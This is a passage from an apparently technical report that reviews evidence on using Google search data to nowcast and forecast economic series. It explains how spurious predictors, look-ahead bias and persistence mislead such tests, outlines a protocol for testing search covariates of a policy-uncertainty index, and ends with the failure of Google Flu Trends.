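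Niesert and colleagues ran this stricter test on unemployment, consumer prices and consumer confidence in five countries. Each model could include any of about 60 categories of Google searches. The nowcasts were monthly and ran from September 2012 to December 2016. The table shows how much the searches changed RMSE, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Country | Unemployment | Consumer prices | Consumer confidence |
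|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −11.5% | +2.0% | +0.6% |
| United States | −5.1% | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Canada | −0.1% | +0.2% | +2.7% |
| Japan | +2.4% | 0.0% | +0.3% |
| Germany | +8.4% | +0.4% | +0.7% |

Search data clearly improved unemployment nowcasts for the United Kingdom and the United States but worsened those for Japan and Germany. Niesert and colleagues count Japan as a success because its average absolute error fell, though only by 0.6%. Search data barely helped with consumer prices or consumer confidence in any country.

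Their explanation is that people know their own situation better than they know the economy. Someone who expects to lose a job may look up unemployment benefits weeks before the official figures record the loss. But few people can estimate this month's inflation rate, and a general feeling that the economy is doing badly does not lead to any particular search.

The benchmark in this test had no surveys or financial data, so even the gains for unemployment might shrink against a fuller model. But the benchmark was also too strong in one respect, because the test assumes that a forecaster on 1 February already knows December's unemployment rate. Niesert and colleagues estimate that the German figure comes out about eight weeks after the month ends and the British figure about six. A real forecaster in those countries would have older official data, and so might gain more from search data than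 the test shows.

*Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe* found that searches improved unemployment nowcasts in Portugal, France and Italy but not in the fourth country studied, and that the gains differed between test periods. It found little sign that searches improved predictions of car sales, in contrast to the 18% improvement in the United States.

### GDP within the quarter

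GDP figures are published quarterly, weeks after the quarter ends, so early information is more valuable. Ferrara and Simoni used their week-by-week equations to nowcast GDP growth in the euro area, the United States and Germany. Their official data include an opinion survey, which first arrives in week 5, and industrial production, which enters the euro area equations in week 11 and the US equations about four weeks earlier.

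Until week 5, searches are the only current data in the model. In the euro area from 2014 to 2016, searches alone gave an RMSE of 0.30 in week 1, compared with 0.18 for the official data in week 5. The US figures were 0.49 and 0.41. In Germany, searches in week 1 had a lower RMSE than the survey a month later (0.23 against 0.40). The OECD's weekly tracker also uses search data before other current data are available.

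These figures show that forecasters can use search data to make an estimate a month earlier, but not that search data are the best information available in week 1. Ferrara and Simoni's main test uses only data about the current quarter, so it leaves out the previous quarter's surveys, which a forecaster would already have. The fairest comparison for those first weeks would be with a forecast based on older surveys and past GDP growth.

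For week 5 onward, where a direct comparison is possible, the table shows how much RMSE changed when Ferrara and Simoni added screened searches to the official data.

| Area and test period | Week 5 | Week 9 | Week 11 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2014–16 | −3% | −13% | +15% | +3% |
| United States, 2014–16 | +1% | −5% | −1% | +1% |
| Germany, 2014–16 | −40% | −42% | −7% | −36% |
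| Euro area, 2017–18 | −46% | −44% | −54% | −59% |
| United States, 2017–18 | −33% | −71% | −66% | −56% |
| Germany, 2017–18 | −41% | −48% | −14% | −55% |

In the calm years from 2014 to 2016, search data improved the US nowcasts very little, and they made the euro area nowcasts worse once industrial production was available. The gains in 2017 and 2018 were much larger. Growth slowed unexpectedly in that period as trade tensions rose, and searches may have reflected the change sooner than the survey did. But each period contains only eight or nine quarters, so one or two good nowcasts could account for much of the difference.

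Part of the German gain comes from a poor benchmark. In 2014–16, the RMSE of the official-data model was 0.29 in week 11 but 0.43 in week 13, although the later model had another month of survey data. A forecaster who noticed this could have kept the week 11 model. Compared with that model, searches in week 13 would have reduced RMSE by 5% instead of 36%. For 2017–18, the reduction would have been 20% instead of 55%.

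Ferrara and Simoni followed the release dates of official data throughout, but used past vintages only for the euro area in 2014–16. Their main conclusions held in that test, which also added the latest published GDP growth to the models. They also expanded the official dataset to 22 series, including sales, exports and unemployment. The extra series rarely improved the euro area nowcasts for 2014–16, but helped in the middle of the quarter in 2017–18.

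#### The 2008–09 recession

The recession test covers six quarters, from the start of 2008 to mid-2009. The next table gives the RMSE of four models in weeks 5 and 13.

| Area and week | Official data only | Searches only, unscreened | Both, unscreened | Both, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, week 5 | 1.53 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| Euro area, week 13 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| United States, week 5 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
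| United States, week 13 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Germany, week 5 | 2.16 | 1.95 | 2.27 | 2.15 |
| Germany, week 13 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 2.66 | 2.59 |

Ferrara and Simoni conclude that searches are more informative than official data in a recession and that forecasters should not screen the search data. The euro area results fit this conclusion well, since using searches alone halved the error in week 5. The German gain was small, and all four models missed by a wide margin. In the United States, the official data gave the best nowcast in both weeks. By week 13, the US model that used only searches had an error 56% higher than the model without them.

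Screening reduced accuracy mainly in the euro area. In Germany it slightly lowered the combined model's error in both weeks, and in the United States it did so in week 13. Götz and Knetsch, in *Google Data in Bridge Equation Models for German GDP*, call the choice of search terms crucial, and that choice was especially hard here. The models had data only from 2005 onward, so the first nowcasts relied on about 11 quarters. With so few observations, roughly 65 of the 1,776 euro area series would pass even the strictest threshold by chance if none had predictive value. Germany and the United States had only 296 candidate series each. Screening may therefore have failed more because of the short sample than because of the recession.

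### Unemployment one to three months ahead

If people start looking for work before they lose their jobs, searches could also predict unemployment in later months. D'Amuri and Marcucci (2012) tested this in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment*, using US searches containing the word "jobs" after subtracting those for "Steve Jobs". Their test ran from March 2007 to June 2011 and compared more than 500 models. The main alternative predictor was the number of new claims for unemployment benefits, which economists already used as an early signal.

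D'Amuri and Marcucci predicted any future values of the search index or benefit claims used in their models from each series' own past, so their results avoid the main form of look-ahead bias. A smaller problem may remain, because they apparently used data from the whole period to remove the seasonal pattern from the search series.

The table shows how much lower the RMSE of the best model with search data was than that of the best model without it. Models with search data could use only observations from 2004 onward, while the models without search data in the last column could use observations going back to 1967.

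| Months ahead | Rivals with data since 2004 | Rivals with data since 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 9% |

The last column is the relevant one for a forecaster, because a forecaster would not discard 37 years of data without a reason. The gains in that column are modest, and the differences in accuracy were not significant at any of the three horizons under the Diebold-Mariano test. The paper's introduction gives larger figures than its results section. For example, it implies a gain of 9% at one month, where the results section gives 4%.

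The gains grow with the horizon in both columns. Most of the difference arose after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, when competing models with the longer history predicted too little unemployment and those with the shorter history predicted too much. The best model with search data stayed closest to the actual rate. Search data remained useful afterwards, as all ten of the best models in a separate test that began in July 2009 included them.

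The published version, *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment* (D'Amuri and Marcucci, 2017), added stronger competing models, which used surveys of consumers and employers and measures of economic policy uncertainty. Models with search data beat most of these, again by more at longer horizons. At short horizons, however, models that used employers' expectations and a longer history of data were more accurate. This is not surprising, since employers know their own hiring plans.

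In the published version, quarterly search-based predictions were also more accurate than those from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members can use any data they like. In the 2012 version, the search-based predictions had a 67% lower mean squared error, or about a 43% lower RMSE. This is the study's most impressive result, but the test period includes the sharpest rise in US unemployment in decades, which many professionals underestimated.

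*Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, a study from the Finnish research institute ETLA, also finds that searches anticipate US unemployment, but that they improve forecasts only modestly and only in some periods. It finds predictive power only at short horizons, whereas D'Amuri and Marcucci found the largest gains three months ahead. In both studies, the gains depend on timing. If searches help mainly when unemployment changes direction, they will look more useful in a test that starts just before a deep recession than in one with a larger share of ordinary months.

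### Employment growth up to a year ahead

*In search of a job* (Borup and Schütte, 2019) reports the largest long-range gains, in forecasts of US employment growth 1 to 12 months ahead. Borup and Schütte started with ten search terms related to "jobs" and used Google's lists of related searches to expand them to 173. Each search series is the average of downloads from 20 days. The downloads had correlations above 0.98 with one another, far higher than those Medeiros and Pires found for "GDP Growth", presumably because many more people search for jobs.

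The rival dataset was also strong, with 128 economic, financial and survey series from FRED-MD, including employment itself. For every forecast, elastic net selected ten predictors from the searches or from the rival dataset, using a rolling window of 48 months. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then turned these into a forecast. One tree might separate months with many searches for "job fair" from the rest, split each group again by searches for "part time job", and predict the average employment growth of the current month's group. Unlike a linear regression, a random forest can capture cases where one search term matters only when searches for another are high.

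Borup and Schütte measure accuracy against a simple average of employment growth over the previous 48 months:

R² = 1 − (model's sum of squared errors) / (simple average's sum of squared errors)

The table shows the best R² for each dataset, in percent, from the random forest and two other methods. The last column shows the results of an autoregression. An R² of zero means the model did no better than the average, and a negative value means it did worse.

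| Months ahead | Searches | Economic data | Both | Past employment growth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 51.8 | 45.3 | 59.2 | −12.4 |
| 9 | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.8 | −67.4 |
| 12 | 59.2 | −9.6 | 23.4 | −108.1 |

Up to six months ahead, forecasts from searches were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from the economic data. The differences in R² amount to a reduction in RMSE of 3% at one month, 4% at three, 6% at six and 27% at nine. At twelve months, forecasts from the economic data were less accurate than the simple average, while forecasts from searches had an RMSE 36% lower than the average's. The published version, *In Search of a Job* (Borup and Schütte, 2022), extends the data to 2019 and reports an R² of 29% to 62%.

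R² rises with the horizon partly because of how the study defines its target. A 12-month forecast predicts average growth over the whole year, not growth in the twelfth month. Random monthly changes largely cancel out in that average, which makes it easier to predict. This averaging does not explain why search data gave better long-range forecasts than the other data, since every model had the same target.

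A better explanation is the recovery from the 2008–09 recession. Borup and Schütte's month-by-month comparison shows that some models with economic data were ahead at first, then did very badly from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and never caught up. They were estimated on a four-year window that included the crash, and probably projected its patterns into the recovery. Forecasts based on searches avoided this mistake. That is a real advantage, but the evidence for it comes from a single recovery, and the 12-month forecasts cover only about ten separate years.

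The long-range result also depends on the model's setup. The next table gives the R², in percent, of the random forest with searches under several alternative setups.

| Version | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.2 | 51.8 | 59.2 |
| Terms based on "unemployment" | 26.4 | 27.4 | 12.0 |
| 36-month window | 21.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| 60-month window | 17.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
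| All past months | 20.8 | 40.9 | 31.9 |

Terms based on "unemployment" worked as well as those based on "jobs" in forecasts one month ahead, but most of the gain from the "unemployment" terms disappeared in forecasts a year ahead. Borup and Schütte suggest that people looking for work are more likely to type "jobs" than "unemployment". That is reasonable, but a forecaster in 2008 would have had to know it in advance.

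They also replaced the searches with random series that had similar statistical properties but no connection to employment. In 10,000 trials, the highest R² at 12 months was 25%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the searches' 59%. But the random series had a median R² of 7% at one month and 12% at three months. A model can apparently beat the 48-month average without any information about employment, so the comparison with the 128 economic series is more informative than the R² itself.

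Borup and Schütte remove trends and seasonal patterns using only past data, so these adjustments do not rely on information that was unavailable at the time of the forecast. They do not say whether they use the economic series as first released or as later revised. Revised figures would probably favour the rival dataset, because forecasters at the time had only the first, less accurate releases. Using them is therefore unlikely to have created the advantage of search data.

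They repeated the forecasts for all 50 US states. The average R² was 22% at one month and 44% at nine months. At short horizons, forecasts were more accurate for states with larger populations, where Google's samples contain more searches and fewer terms fall below its privacy threshold. Smaller samples and the privacy threshold would also limit an uncertainty index for a small country.

### Applying the results to a newspaper index

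The gains from using search data to estimate the current period are the least relevant to a newspaper index, because they depend on official statistics being slow. A forecaster of GDP has no official data on a quarter in its first weeks, whereas daily EPU values come out the next day. Suppose the daily index averages 200 over the first 20 days of a 30-day month and 260 over the last ten. The whole month then averages 220, so a forecast of 200 based on the first 20 days would be only 20 points too low, and searches could correct only part of that error. Searches could add more to estimates of a climate policy index that isn't updated daily.

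Revisions also matter less for the EPU index. The broader index changes after publication, but unlike many official statistics, its news component does not depend on late survey returns. A test on past EPU data is therefore closer to a real forecast than a test on revised GDP, as long as any economic covariates use the vintages available at the time of the forecast.

Forecasts of later months do not depend on publication delays, so the evidence on unemployment and employment is more relevant here. It shows that searches can contain information about the future that surveys and financial data lack. But people who search for jobs often know something about their own prospects, whereas few people who search for "tariff" know what the government will announce next month. Bontempi and colleagues also found that searches on trade policy follow the news.

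Policy uncertainty is in this respect more like consumer confidence or inflation, for which Niesert and colleagues found almost no gain from search data. The exceptions are probably policies, such as a change in benefits, that affect people directly and that they hear about before newspapers cover them much. This fits Bantis's finding that searches help predict disagreement about inflation among households but not among professionals.

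Job searches might still help indirectly, by warning of a recession that later leads to disputes over taxes and spending. The US employment studies offer some evidence that job searches can give such a warning. The evidence that a recession leads to these disputes is weaker, since *New News is Bad News* found no detectable relationship between unemployment and US policy uncertainty a year later. A forecaster could test the idea by adding job searches to a model that already contains employers' expectations and stock market volatility, which may give the same warning.

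## How searching for predictors produces false ones

A search term can closely match an uncertainty index by chance if a forecaster tries enough terms. Each extra term, lag or model is another opportunity for a chance match, so the best result of a long search is likely to look good even if none of the terms has predictive value. An accuracy test corrects for this only if it accounts for every choice the forecaster made, including the choice of terms.

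### How many trials it takes

Suppose a forecaster has 60 monthly observations and tests 100 series, none of which is related to the target. The correlation between any one series and the target is zero on average, with a typical error of about 1/√60, or 0.13. The largest of 100 such errors is usually about 2.7 times the typical one, so the strongest correlation will be about 0.35, positive or negative. The series with that correlation appears to explain 12% of the target's variance. It also looks highly significant, because a single unrelated series would show a correlation this strong only about 0.6% of the time.

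| Unrelated series tried | Chance that at least one passes at the 5% level | Typical strongest correlation, 60 months | Typical strongest correlation, 210 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The number of candidate predictors grows quickly. Thirty search terms, each entered as a level, a monthly change and an annual change, at lags of one, two and three months, make 270 candidates.

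The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of trials. With 100 trials, each series must pass at the 0.05% level instead of 5%, which requires a correlation of about 0.44 in 60 months of data. A real predictor with a correlation of 0.35 would usually fail, so a long search also makes real predictors harder to recognise. The number of trials should include the terms a forecaster tried and dropped, and arguably those that other researchers tried on the same data.

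### Why persistent series make it worse

The table assumes that each month is independent of the last. Uncertainty indices and many search series are persistent, which makes chance correlations between them much larger. The extreme case is a pair of random walks, series that change by a random amount each month and have no tendency to return to a fixed level. The statistician Udny Yule described their "nonsense correlation" in 1926. Ernst and Huang (2023), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, cite a variance of 0.2405 for the correlation between two independent random walks. That is a standard deviation of 0.49, so a correlation of 0.5 is unremarkable. Collecting more months of data does not make such correlations rarer, because longer random walks wander further.

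Measures that detect curved relationships have the same weakness. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows this for distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are independent.

Most uncertainty indices are less extreme than a random walk. Ernst and Huang study two independent series that each keep a share a of last month's deviation from average. In a large sample of n months, their results imply:

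variance of the chance correlation ≈ (1/n) × (1 + a²) / (1 − a²)

The next table applies the formula to 210 months. The second column gives the number of independent months that would produce the same spread of correlations. The last row is only approximate, because the formula is less accurate when persistence is high.

| Share carried over, a | Equivalent independent months | Typical chance correlation | Typical strongest of 100 |
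|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 72 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

If the two series differ in persistence, the product of their two shares replaces a². One remedy is to predict the index from its own past first. The remaining errors have little persistence, so the product is close to zero even if the search series is very persistent. False predictors are more likely when a forecaster regresses the level of an index directly on the level of a search series without including past values of the index, or when the two series share a trend.

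Removing visible persistence does not always prevent false predictors. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, simulated monthly stock returns, which show little persistence. A hidden component made up 10% of their variance, and none of the candidate predictors was connected to it. In each simulation, an analyst tried up to 250 predictors and kept the one with the best fit. The table gives the t-statistic that predictor needed to be significant at the 5% level, compared with the usual threshold of about 2.

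| Predictors tried | 66 months, low persistence | 824 months, low persistence | 66 months, high persistence | 824 months, high persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 250 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

In the high-persistence columns, the hidden component keeps 95% of its value each month, and the predictors are typically about as persistent. With 824 months, trying ten persistent predictors requires a higher threshold than trying 250 less persistent ones. Searching and persistence reinforce each other because the search is most likely to select the most persistent candidates.

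Ferson and colleagues used standard errors designed for correlated data, but these did not solve the problem. In one case with 66 months of data, allowing up to 36 lags in the correction instead of 12 raised the required t-statistic from 2.9 to 4.8, because the standard errors became too noisy.

A re-examination of 13 published predictors of the US stock market covered 17 statistics that had passed the usual significance tests. Seven were no longer significant after accounting for the predictors' persistence alone. If researchers had also tried just ten candidates before publishing, all the results could have been due to luck.

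Ferson and colleagues find it suspicious that the published predictors have a median persistence of 95%, compared with 2% for 500 randomly chosen economic series. The simulations are stronger evidence, because this comparison exaggerates the difference. Ferson and colleagues had converted 361 of the 500 series to monthly changes, which are usually much less persistent than levels.

### Finance terms against arcade games

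Tobias Preis and co-authors reported in 2013 that Google searches could predict the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Their trading rule compares this week's search volume, v(t), with its average over the previous k weeks:

surprise(t) = v(t) − average of v(t−1), …, v(t−k)

The rule is to bet that the stock index will fall in the week after a positive surprise and rise in the week after a negative one. The best term was "debt", with a t-statistic of 2.3, followed by "color" with 2.2. Only "debt" attracted much comment, because people could think of a reason why it would predict the index.

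In *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) tested whether terms unrelated to finance would do as well. They collected search data for 200 medical conditions, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games that they expected people to have known before 2004. They applied the same rule, with k = 10, to a fund that tracks the S&P 500, holding each position from Monday's close to Friday's. The table gives the most extreme t-statistics in each group. A large negative value matters as much as an equally large positive one, because a trader could reverse the rule.

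| Terms | Three highest | Three lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conditions | bone cancer 2.4, gout 2.2, alopecia 2.2 | multiple sclerosis −2.1, muscle cramps −1.9, premenstrual syndrome −1.8 |
| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500 2.4, Alfa Romeo Spider 1.7, Iso Grifo 1.7 | Chevrolet Impala −1.9, Triumph 2000 −1.9, Jaguar E-type −1.7 |
| Arcade games | Moon Patrol 2.7, Crystal Castles 2.4, Street Fighter 2.3 | Moon Buggy −2.1, Bubbles −2.0, Rampage −1.7 |
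| Terms from Preis and co-authors | investment 2.0, Nasdaq 2.0, bonds 1.9 | labor −1.5, housing −1.2, success −1.2 |

Of the search terms tested, the best predictor of the stock market was "Moon Patrol", the name of an arcade game, with a t-statistic of 2.7. Luck alone could explain that result, because the most extreme t-statistic among 400 independent useless terms would typically be about 3.1. "Debt" fell out of the top three finance terms after slight changes to the fund and trading days.

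"Moon Patrol" even passed a robustness check. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied k from 2 to 30, the t-statistic of "debt" mostly stayed between 1 and 2, while that of "Moon Patrol" was higher and more stable. Neighbouring values of k use nearly the same data, so a result that arises by luck at one value tends to appear at nearby values too.

The researchers also gave each group of terms to a more sophisticated trading system that used search volumes, their lags and moving averages, and past returns. None of the four groups predicted the index significantly. However, the finance terms tended to have positive t-statistics under the simple rule, which may reflect a weak signal. The system also made a profit when the researchers paired other terms with suitable assets.

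Past prices alone might have earned that profit. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014) tested this possibility in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, trading S&P 100 stocks using searches for company names, stock symbols and a few other simple terms. After trading costs, the system earned 0.183% a week from search data, 0.169% from past returns and 0.171% from both. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). With simpler inputs, past returns did better under one learning method and search data did better under others. Stock returns are harder to predict than a persistent uncertainty index, so this negative result does not directly apply to uncertainty forecasts, but comparisons with unrelated search terms and with past values are useful there too.

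### Where the test window leaks into the model

A forecaster can estimate every coefficient from past data and still use information from the future, most often through the list of search terms. Preis and co-authors took terms from editions of the *Financial Times* published between August 2004 and June 2011, then tested them on data from 2004. Each week's trade relied only on searches up to that week, but a trader in 2004 could not have read the 2011 newspapers. Averaged over all values of k from 1 to 100, trading on these terms made a small profit that was indistinguishable from zero (t = 0.37). It made none from 2011 onward, when the list contained little or no hindsight.

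Tools that suggest related terms can hide the same problem. Google Sets, a service that proposed related words, returned "debt", among others, when Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed entered "finance". Nobody could find out what it would have returned in 2004. A forecaster of policy uncertainty who adds "tariff" to a test that starts in 2010 should ask whether the word would have been on the list before the trade disputes of 2018 and 2025.

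Useless predictors can also look good when forecasters screen candidates on data that include the test period. Suppose a forecaster has 60 independent months of data and 100 useless candidates, picks the one most correlated with the target over all 60 months, fits it on the first 48 and tests it on the last 12. On average, its squared error in the test will be roughly 8% lower than that of a forecast that always predicts the mean, because the forecaster used the test months to choose it. If the forecaster picks the best candidate from the first 48 months alone, then fits and tests it the same way, its squared error will be about 15% higher than that of the mean forecast.

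Choosing the model's structure by its test error has the same effect. Besher and colleagues may have done this, since they do not state which months they used to choose their trend and seasonal components. Four optional components allow 15 combinations. If luck alone makes the test RMSE of different combinations vary by 5%, and their errors are independent, the best of 15 will look almost 9% better than average, which is about as large as the gain from search data in Besher and colleagues' 24-month test. Hindsight also affects tests that apply modern algorithms and computers to years when nobody had them, which Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed call "tool bias".

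Revised data give a test more accurate inputs than a real forecaster would have had. In spring 2026, for example, the broader US EPU index for January was revised by almost 12 points. If a model carries 70% of January's value into its February forecast, using the revised value instead of the original changes the forecast by about 8 points. Sometimes the data were not available at all. According to Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed, Google updated Trends only every few months, at irregular times, before August 2008, so a test of weekly forecasts for 2006 simulates forecasts that nobody could have made.

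The download date matters because Google's samples differ from day to day, as Medeiros and Pires measured. A forecaster who downloads a series again after a disappointing result and keeps the better version has run another trial. Google also changed its format in 2012, from decimal values with error margins to whole numbers. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed cite the coarser rounding as one reason members of the trading website Quantopian could not reproduce the results of Preis and co-authors until the original data became public. Saving every download with its date makes it possible to check results against the data that produced them.

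### What each defence can show

Testing from many starting dates, or forecast origins, makes the result depend less on lucky timing. The climate policy study used one test window per horizon, so a single unusual year could decide the result. France and Shi instead moved a training window forward one month at a time. They used Google searches for 100 major brands to nowcast six monthly US series from 2008 to 2017, and used an autoregression as the benchmark. The table gives the average percentage error for the unemployment rate with a 60-month window.

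| Model | Error in the training months | Error in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.05% | 1.36% |
| All 100 brand series | 0.14% | 24.43% |
| Stepwise selection | 0.26% | 2.94% |
| LASSO | 0.86% | 1.29% |
| One common factor | 0.94% | 1.24% |

The models that fitted past data most closely made the worst forecasts. Neither the full model nor stepwise selection beat the benchmark on new data for any of the six series at any of the three window lengths. LASSO and the common factor beat it for unemployment with windows of 30 and 60 months, but not with 90. The 90-month version could be tested only on the last two and a half years, so the difference may come from the test period rather than the window length.

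Testing forecasts from many different dates cannot correct a biased list of search terms, because every forecast uses the same list. France and Shi took their brands from a 2017 ranking, which favours companies that had done well during the test period. This hindsight probably matters less for forecasting unemployment than it would for share prices.

Repeating the selection within each training sample lets the test reflect the errors that selection introduces. At every forecast origin, the forecaster screens the search terms and chooses the penalty and model structure again, using only data available by then. If the selected terms change completely every few months, that is also a reason not to interpret them as causes. But repeating the selection cannot remove terms that were put on the candidate list only because of hindsight.

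A no-covariate benchmark tests only whether search data improve on a forecast made from the target's own past values. To test whether search data add anything to stock market volatility or surveys, forecasters need a second benchmark that includes those series.

Placebo terms measure how well the whole procedure does when there is nothing to find. The forecaster replaces the real list with unrelated terms, reruns every step and repeats this with many such lists. If m placebo lists produce b results at least as good as the real one, then:

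p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

With 99 placebo lists, the real list passes at the 5% level if no more than four of them forecast at least as well. Placebo terms are better than random numbers because they share Google's sampling noise, drift and changes in method. They should also be about as popular as the real terms, since rare terms are noisier and easier to beat. Medical conditions would be a poor choice for a test that includes 2020, when the pandemic affected both health searches and policy uncertainty. Random numbers are still useful for finding programming errors, because a model that forecasts well from them must be using future data.

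Formal tests ask whether a difference in accuracy could be luck. The Diebold-Mariano test takes d, the benchmark's squared error minus the covariate model's squared error, for each of n forecasts:

DM = (average of d) / √(V / n)

V is the variance of d, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring forecasts. If the average gain is 50, the standard deviation of d is 400 and there are 100 independent forecasts, the statistic is 50/40 = 1.25, which is too small to be significant. The test suits a comparison of two forecasts that the researcher fixed in advance, and does not account for a search through many models.

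Comparing forecast errors directly also puts covariates at a disadvantage when the larger model contains the benchmark. If the true coefficients are zero, estimating them adds noise, so the larger model should have a slightly larger error. The Clark-West test corrects for this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's mean squared error. Suppose the mean squared error is 100 for the benchmark and 103 with search data, and the average squared difference between the forecasts is 8. The test then compares 100 with 95. Its result can indicate that searches contain information about the index even though using them made the forecasts worse, so a forecaster who wants accuracy should look at the unadjusted errors first.

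When a researcher compares many models with a benchmark, White's reality check resamples the forecast errors thousands of times to estimate how large the best model's advantage would be if no model were truly better than the benchmark. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability refines this by dividing each model's gain by its own standard error and limiting the influence of very poor models, which can otherwise make a good one harder to detect. Both tests need the errors of every model the researcher tried. If the researcher leaves out 200 abandoned versions, the p-value is too small, and readers cannot tell.

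### A sound test for a monthly index

The number of forecasts needed depends on the size of the gain. Let g be the proportional reduction in mean squared error from adding searches. For one-month forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors, a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gain if the number of forecasts is about:

n = 6.2 × (4/g − 2)

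| Reduction in RMSE | g | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 240 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 120 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 55 |

These are minimum figures because spikes in uncertainty make the errors less regular than assumed. The first forecast also needs training data. With 120 months and five covariates, estimation error adds about 4% to the expected squared error, which is tolerable. Detecting a 10% gain therefore requires at least 240 months of data in total, and detecting a 5% gain requires at least 360. Google's data from January 2004 to November 2026 cover 275 months.

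A test of search covariates for the news-only US EPU index could proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at any search data, write down the target, the error measure, the horizons (one and three months) and the benchmark. A model with the index's last value and its averages over 3 and 12 months would be a reasonable benchmark. Add a second one that includes stock market volatility.
2. Build the list of terms from documents published before 2014, such as Federal Reserve reports. To keep it current, add terms each January from the previous year's documents, by a fixed rule.
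3. Download US data for each term on at least seven different days, average the results and save the originals.
4. Fit the models on January 2004 to December 2013, using the vintages available at the time where they exist. Carry out the screening, choice of penalty and choice of model structure within those ten years, then forecast January and March 2014.
5. Add one month and repeat the whole of the previous step, until the data run out in November 2026. This gives 155 one-month forecasts and 153 three-month forecasts.
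6. Compare the errors with both benchmarks using the Diebold-Mariano test, and plot the running total of d. If the total jumps in two or three months and is flat otherwise, the gain depends on a few events. If the test includes several search models, apply Hansen's test to all of them.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with 99 lists of placebo terms.
8. Freeze the procedure and publish a new forecast every month, before the outcome is known.

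With 155 one-month forecasts, the test could detect a reduction in RMSE of about 8%. Three-month forecasts overlap, so 153 of them may contain only as much information as 51 separate ones, enough to detect a reduction of about 20%. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed recommend setting aside part of the data and using it only once. This protects well against repeated trials, but with 36 reserved months the test would reliably detect only a reduction of about 30%. The whole test period contains only six separate 24-month forecasts, so no statistical test can settle whether search data improve forecasts that far ahead.

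## Why a search-based relationship stops working

A good test can show that searches improved forecasts up to November 2026, but not that they will still do so in 2028. When a search term stops predicting an index, either the relationship was never real or it changed. Let b(t) be the true coefficient on searches in month t. If the relationship was never real, b(t) is zero in every month, and the apparent effect came from luck or a shared trend. If it changed, b(t) might be 0.5 for ten years and 0.1 afterwards.

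The timing of the failure helps distinguish a false predictor from a real one that has stopped working. A false predictor usually fails as soon as it is tested on months that weren't used to select it, while a real one works on new data for a while and then deteriorates. Re-estimating the coefficient can fix a real predictor but not a false one, because the new coefficient would also be meaningless. Google Flu Trends, the best-documented failure of a search-based model, probably had both problems.

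### The rise and failure of Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published that share one to two weeks late, while search data were available within a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tested each of the 50 million most common US queries in this equation:

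logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the query's share of all searches, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). The queries were ranked by how well they matched CDC data across nine regions, and the shares of the best 45 were added to form Q. Adding more queries made the estimates worse, especially when the 81st, "oscar nominations", was included.

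All 45 queries in the model concerned flu or related illnesses, but 19 of the 55 queries ranked next did not. "High school basketball", for example, ranked well because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The model had only 128 weeks of data per region, all from flu seasons, which made searches about flu hard to distinguish from searches that rise in winter for other reasons. It still achieved an average correlation of 0.97 in a test on 42 later weeks, but those weeks also contained only seasonal flu.

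*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the Google Flu Trends model almost completely missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in spring 2009. At the peak, 2.7% of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but the model estimated 1.5%. Over the whole wave, it picked up only 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

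Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, traced much of the failure to indirect search terms. Searches for complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the model's search volume and were less frequent than the number of doctor visits implied. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures.

Google released a new model in September 2009 with about 160 terms, mostly for flu and its symptoms. Its correlation with CDC data for the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original, but Google had fitted the new model to that wave. Olson and colleagues show that the new model's R² fell from 0.94 on the data used to build it to 0.73 afterwards.

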